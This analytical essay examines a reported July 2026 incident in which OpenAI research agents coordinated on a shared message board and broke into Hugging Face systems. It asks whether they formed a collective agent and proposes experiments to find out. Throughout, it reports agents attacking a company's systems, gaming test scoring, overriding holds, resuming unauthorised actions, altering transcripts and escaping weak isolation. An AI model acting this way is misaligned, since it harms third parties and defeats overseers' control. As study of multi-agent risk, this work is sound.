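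Too many other things changed for this to show what happens when a group loses its leaders. The same event ended the runs of many ordinary agents, from at least two batches that had started at different times. If half of all agents disappear and the rest carry on as before, the number of messages falls by half, whether or not any of the missing agents were leaders. The intrusion had also failed to achieve the agents' aims, so some may have been giving up on it anyway. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out.

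Wijk and colleagues do not report whether each surviving agent became less active or less coordinated, or whether those that had depended on a lost coordinator changed more than the others. Some organisation clearly survived, since the agents returned to earlier projects and, on 13 July, began using signatures. The agent CDA23, which posted the first signed message, was an important coordinator that day. This fits the idea that other agents can fill a vacant role, but there is no evidence that CDA23 became a coordinator because the earlier ones had gone.

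### Gaps in the evidence

Wijk and colleagues worked from the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less. Agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts as tests, and the investigators can't rule out larger alterations that they missed.

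The transcripts recorded only roughly when each run began and ended, so the investigators estimated most of the times in this history from moments in between when an agent happened to see a clock. When they checked the method against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the order of two events and make it seem that one agent had copied another when it hadn't.

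The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The same model powered about 5% of the agents on the board. The analyst agents made mistakes and often took on the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues worry that they may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

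The evidence about how the agents organised themselves is particularly uncertain. The estimate that the successor sent 10% of assignments combines two different criteria for what counts as an assignment. Nobody closely checked the tags for the 100 agents' motives. The investigators had an AI search all the transcripts for team structures, but had time to read little of what it found. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their last visit, when they discovered it was an agent's name.

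OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The board remained in use after 13 July, and a later wave of agents found it and adopted the habit of signing messages. The investigators did not study how that group was organised.

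They also had no access to the research model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. They therefore couldn't rerun the same agents with the successor or the founder's notes removed to see whether a similar hierarchy would form.

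## Whether the July 2026 agents formed a collective agent

The agents on the July message board divided up work, followed each other's commands and turned to the same target within hours. Some commentators saw this as the beginnings of a machine civilisation, and others as an ordinary security failure. The writer Venkatesh Rao argues in a newsletter post, written with AI assistance, that both readings miss the interesting part. The agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an independent goal.

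The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whose critique Rao discusses, stresses that OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards on poorly isolated systems. On this view, talk of "rogue" agents distracts from bad objectives and bad security. Rao accepts much of this, but points out that ordinary parts can produce unusual organisation, as ants make complex trails with simple chemicals. Better security might prevent another incident without showing whether the group had acted as a single agent.

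### Signs of a single agent

The most informative belief the agents shared was their mistaken belief that the scoring would check how they had found their answers. When many agents believe something true, each may have found it separately. This false belief passed between agents, since the founder told its successor that the scoring was strict about this. Some agents also warned newcomers not to look at the answers, to preserve the newcomers' chance of passing. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of this as "a failed metagame". But the agreement also had a source outside the board, because agents had read the same paper about the test.

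The agents also had a common project of finding a general way to pass. Most of them needed this for their own tasks, so help from agents with little to gain is better evidence of a group goal. V8SAME already had the answer to its own task when it confirmed to the board that the others' method gave the same result. JAN183411 reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". Still, general helpfulness would be enough to explain both cases, and an agent can help others without forming a group with them.

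Continuity is harder to judge. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments, writes that the agents created a new channel after OpenAI removed the old one. The agents on the new channel came from later runs, so this was probably the same model repeating a behaviour rather than a group repairing itself, as an ant colony does when it replaces lost workers. The founder's handover to its successor is better evidence of continuity, because the work outlasted the agent that started it.

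Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the others. The recruiters chose agents with the least to lose, as a single agent controlling all of them would. But when volunteers already expected to fail, their volunteering is weak evidence about their goal.

The informative cases are agents that still had a chance of passing. Suppose such an agent has a 30% chance and could give it up to raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.3 expected passes and gain 1, so an agent would accept this trade if it served the group but not if it served only itself. Agent 49903 withdrew its experiment while it still thought it could pass. Even this case is unclear, because the agent also thought the experiment would add little to the information the board already had.

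### Signs of many agents

No procedure turned the agents' views into a decision for the whole board. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private data set, 38148c, the agent whose discovery had opened the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the idea. The board therefore refused to manipulate one person while it was attacking a company's systems. Individuals can be inconsistent like this too, but here the rule depended on which agent happened to answer.

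Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's holds. The board had no regular way to settle such conflicts, which counts against the agents having formed a group agent. Conflict alone doesn't rule that out, since List allows the members of a group agent to disagree bitterly.

Wijk and colleagues sorted about 70,000 messages, excluding files, and found that about 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and only 5% were commands such as assignments, plans, holds and vetoes. They classified each message by how it began, so they missed assignments sent as replies. Even so, the board seems to have worked more as an exchange than as a chain of command.

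The strongest evidence against a separate group goal is that the members' own goals explain so much of the group's behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, although the researchers didn't notice agents taking advantage of others' efforts. *Deviant Machines* also points out that accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues found that most wanted to learn about the scoring. Anyone predicting the group's behaviour from a single goal would first have to decide which goal to use.

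### Other explanations for the coordination

About 95% of the participants ran on one research model, so some of the apparent coordination may have been copies reacting alike. This would explain why agents invented personal mailboxes at least twice. It may also explain why they often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to follow, since copies working on similar tasks share a lot of context. Hundreds of copies could have read the same announcement about Hugging Face and each decided to join.

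However, similar reactions can't explain why copies did different jobs at the same time. One agent ran an experiment that others had prepared, because a recruiter had asked that agent in particular. Wijk and colleagues counted almost 25,000 messages to or from a named agent and suspect the true number is much higher. Without the board, the copies could not have divided up an experiment, though they might all still have looked for ways to cheat.

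The agents may instead have been following instructions. OpenAI says that in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs, agents could delegate work to other agents, which could communicate with one another. Agents on the board may therefore have treated requests from strangers as orders. KAM1196A's reasoning before its risky experiment included the words "We should obey collective". An agent that obeys doesn't have to share the group's goal, just as an employee can follow an order without caring about the company's profits.

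But some agents refused to do what they were told, one vetoed a proposal, and many shared discoveries that nobody had asked for. An AI system tagged the motives of some agents, and most of those agents did not mention an assignment. Training might instead have taught the agents to value a team's success, for instance if OpenAI had rewarded whole teams. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the investigators' report.

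If training made the agents obedient, their willingness to take risks should depend on who asked and how forcefully. If it made them value the team's success, their willingness should depend on how many others would benefit. The record contains examples that fit each explanation. In either case, training would make the cooperation less emergent, but it would not rule out a collective agent, just as people find it useful to predict what an army will do even though its soldiers were trained to cooperate.

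According to Rao, the agents told themselves a story grander than their situation. Small cues similarly set off elaborate daydreams in James Thurber's "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty" (1939), where driving a car becomes commanding a Navy hydroplane. Rao's clearest example is the agents' belief about scoring, which grew from a passage in a paper into a theory that seeing an answer "poisoned" an agent. The agents' talk of teams, owners and authorisation may likewise have suggested more of an organisation than they had.

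Rao also gives the best reply to this argument, which is that a false story can guide competent action. In Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941), a robot worships a power station's energy converter and runs the station perfectly. Similarly, agents that read "HOLD" on the board often did wait. Rao suggests testing whether an agent's narration matters by replacing it with "working on it" and seeing whether the agent's later actions change. Until someone runs this test, the agents' actions are better evidence of organisation than their own descriptions.

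The AI analysts could have exaggerated the story further, because they tended to side with the agents they were studying. One analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The analysts may also have picked the episodes that made the board look most organised.

Some of the evidence depends less on the analysts' judgment. The message counts came from fixed text patterns, and digital signatures can be checked against their keys. The analysis could also understate how organised the agents were, since it undercounted addressed messages. The main doubt is how typical the best stories are, because a few impressive teams could have supplied them even if most of the board was much less organised.

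### Many agents, or one agent in many places

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes another instance of an agent's own model as "for all intents and purposes a clone". It might therefore seem that there had only ever been one agent, running in many places, and so the board didn't turn many agents into one.

The agents' behaviour fits badly with the idea that they formed a collective agent. They had to ask each other for information, persuade reluctant volunteers and eventually sign their messages to prove who had sent them. The successor chose its name to distinguish itself from the founder, although both had the same task. If an experimenter changed one instance's task, only that instance would change its plans directly, and the others would have to learn of the change through a message. Each instance was therefore an agent in its own right.

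The group's members also differed from the model's instances. Most of the agents taking the test never joined the board, and some of those that did ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Knowing the model helps an observer predict how an instance will react to a message, but to predict what the group will do, the observer also has to know which instances are connected and what each has read.

Copies might also act as one in a subtler way. Suppose 51 copies each have a 40% chance of passing, and each can give up 20 percentage points to add one point to every other copy's chance. A copy that considers only its own choice should refuse. But if all 51 reason alike and will make the same choice, accepting the trade raises each copy's chance to 70%, because each loses 20 points and gains 50 from the others. Some decision theorists hold that an agent in this position should choose as if it were choosing for all the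 copies.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw signs of such reasoning in the July agents. Rao objects that learned teamwork, general helpfulness, imitation of human roles or ordinary reciprocity could produce the same behaviour. When the agents wrote about "exact duplicates", they meant agents with the same task. Rao suggests varying whether agents believe the others are copies of themselves. If agents made more sacrifices for copies than for equally needy strangers, Mowshowitz's reading would be more convincing.

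### Swarm, tribe or Board

The agents called their group a "swarm", and some commentators argue that the word changed their behaviour. The word suggests both collective intelligence and overwhelming attacks, and a model that describes itself as part of a swarm may act accordingly. Each agent that used the word would make others more likely to use it. The *OpenAI-HuggingFace* experiment makes some effect plausible, since one sentence about the agents' training changed how often they contacted others. But agents on the board also wrote about "peers" and "the collective", and Wijk and colleagues do not compare agents that used different words. An experimenter could change only that word in the messages and see whether agents took more risks.

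Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, prefers to call the group a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, while members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast them. Morris argues that the July agents developed these tribal features spontaneously and in the same order as humans.

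The timeline fits only loosely. Shared conventions came first, but the founder passed its work to a successor on the same day that agents began risking their tasks, and before some of those experiments. The agents had also learned from human writing, so they could imitate institutions that humans had needed many generations to develop. Morris says a few compromised members can lead the rest of a swarm astray. The July board had the same weakness, since a "GO" from an agent with no real authority led another to resume an action it knew was unauthorised.

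Baronchelli makes the more modest claim that the group showed collective cognition, meaning that it could know and do things together, whether or not the agents or the group were conscious. The full investigations, published later, support the claim of collective cognition with evidence of shared files and joint experiments. But collective cognition concerns only knowledge and ability, and Baronchelli sees no sign that the agents adopted a goal opposed to the one they had been given.

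In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) distinguishes the message board, only a place to leave text, from "the Board", the social order that agents created by using it. The agents made conventions and commitments and treated them as reasons to act. Grinbaum places the Board between a sum of individuals and a corporate agent. Its members had different roles, and it outlasted particular members, but it had no clear boundary or unified way of making decisions. Queues and markets also constrain the people who create them, so a social order can have this kind of authority over its members without a group goal.

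Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone. Grinbaum argues that people turn gradual processes into founding scenes like this, and does not look for such an oath in the July record. The founder only asked for help, and another board already existed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel nevertheless compared the founder to Philip of Macedon, which would make the successor Alexander the Great.

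Grinbaum considers the successor an important coordinator but "not the sovereign author of the collective project". The record supports this, because other agents made most of the assignments and led the intrusion. Grinbaum also warns that treating the group as the culprit can draw attention away from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

### The criteria applied

The table applies the philosophical and causal accounts to the board as a whole, except where it mentions smaller teams.

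| Account | Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | The group has beliefs | Partly met | Agents shared records and a theory of the scoring, but had no procedure for agreeing on what the group believed |
| List | The group has goals | Not shown | Most members' own tasks already gave them the main aim |
| List | The group acts on its beliefs and goals | Partly met | Joint experiments worked, but agents also spoiled each other's work |
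| List and Pettit | The group keeps its judgments coherent | Unmet | No procedure covered the whole board |
| Bratman | Members share an intention and fit their plans together | Met in some teams | Agents prepared experiments for each other and guarded shared files |
| Gilbert | Members are jointly committed | Perhaps met in a few cases | A colleague held KAM1196A to its promise |
| Bhargava and Velasquez | The group's intention causes its acts | Untested | Nobody changed a stated group goal to see what followed |
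| Jørgensen and colleagues | The group responds to its context, even with the same inputs | Untested | The group changed course after new messages, but those were new inputs |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | One goal predicts how the group responds to interventions | Untested | Nobody intervened in a controlled way |

The smaller teams are better candidates for collective agents than the whole board. The team that restored a missing file had a common plan, a rule about who could change the file and a way for members to object. That comes close to a simple collective agent, although it may have lasted only as long as the job. The board contained many such teams, along with agents that mostly worked alone, so some parts of it may have formed collective agents while others did not.

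On current evidence, the board was an organised population with shared knowledge, and there is no good reason to attribute a separate goal to it. The causal test could still change this conclusion.

### Experiments that could decide it

OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, so any new experiment would probably have to use other models. Getting agents to communicate may be easy, but a shared channel does not guarantee that agents with something to offer will look for those that need it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one configuration line that listed a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another.

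The July incident also prompted the experiment in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which gave a group of agents a research problem. This can show what a group can do, but a common assignment gives every member the same goal from the start. Rao's proposal is more useful here because it would give many agents difficult separate tasks and a safe shared space, without the security failures. If these agents also organised themselves, bad security would not explain why the July agents did so, although it would still explain how they escaped.

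An experimenter could then save the state of such a group and restart it many times, removing the main coordinator in some copies and an ordinary agent with the same remaining budget in others. This would separate the effect of losing a leader from the effect of losing a worker, since both losses happened together on 12 July. If other agents took over the coordinator's projects, the organisation would not depend on one member. But they might do so for their own reasons, so this wouldn't establish that the group had a goal.

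Changing the members' tasks would test the goal more directly. Suppose the experimenter convinced half the agents that they had already passed. Agents that had cooperated only for their own sake should then leave. Those that stayed might be committed to the group, or might be generally helpful. To tell these apart, the experimenter could offer them an equally useful way to help agents outside the group. A generally helpful agent would have no reason to prefer either option, while an agent committed to the group would keep working for it.

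Experiments with mixed groups would test whether coordination depends on the agents being copies of the same model. Some groups would use one model, some another, and some an equal mix of the two, all with the same tasks. If coordination came from shared dispositions, it should be weaker in the mixed groups or occur mainly between agents running the same model. The July records allow a rough first check, because the investigators' last and largest set of transcripts included 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 1,074 from the research model. Comparing agents with similar tasks and budgets would show whether Sol agents accepted assignments from research-model agents as readily as other research-model agents did.

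An experimenter could also correct a false belief by giving one agent convincing proof that the scoring checks only the answer. If the news spread and the agents stopped the projects based on the old belief, the group would have revised a belief much as a single agent does. If the informed agent submitted its answer without telling the others, and they carried on, each agent would have held the belief separately.
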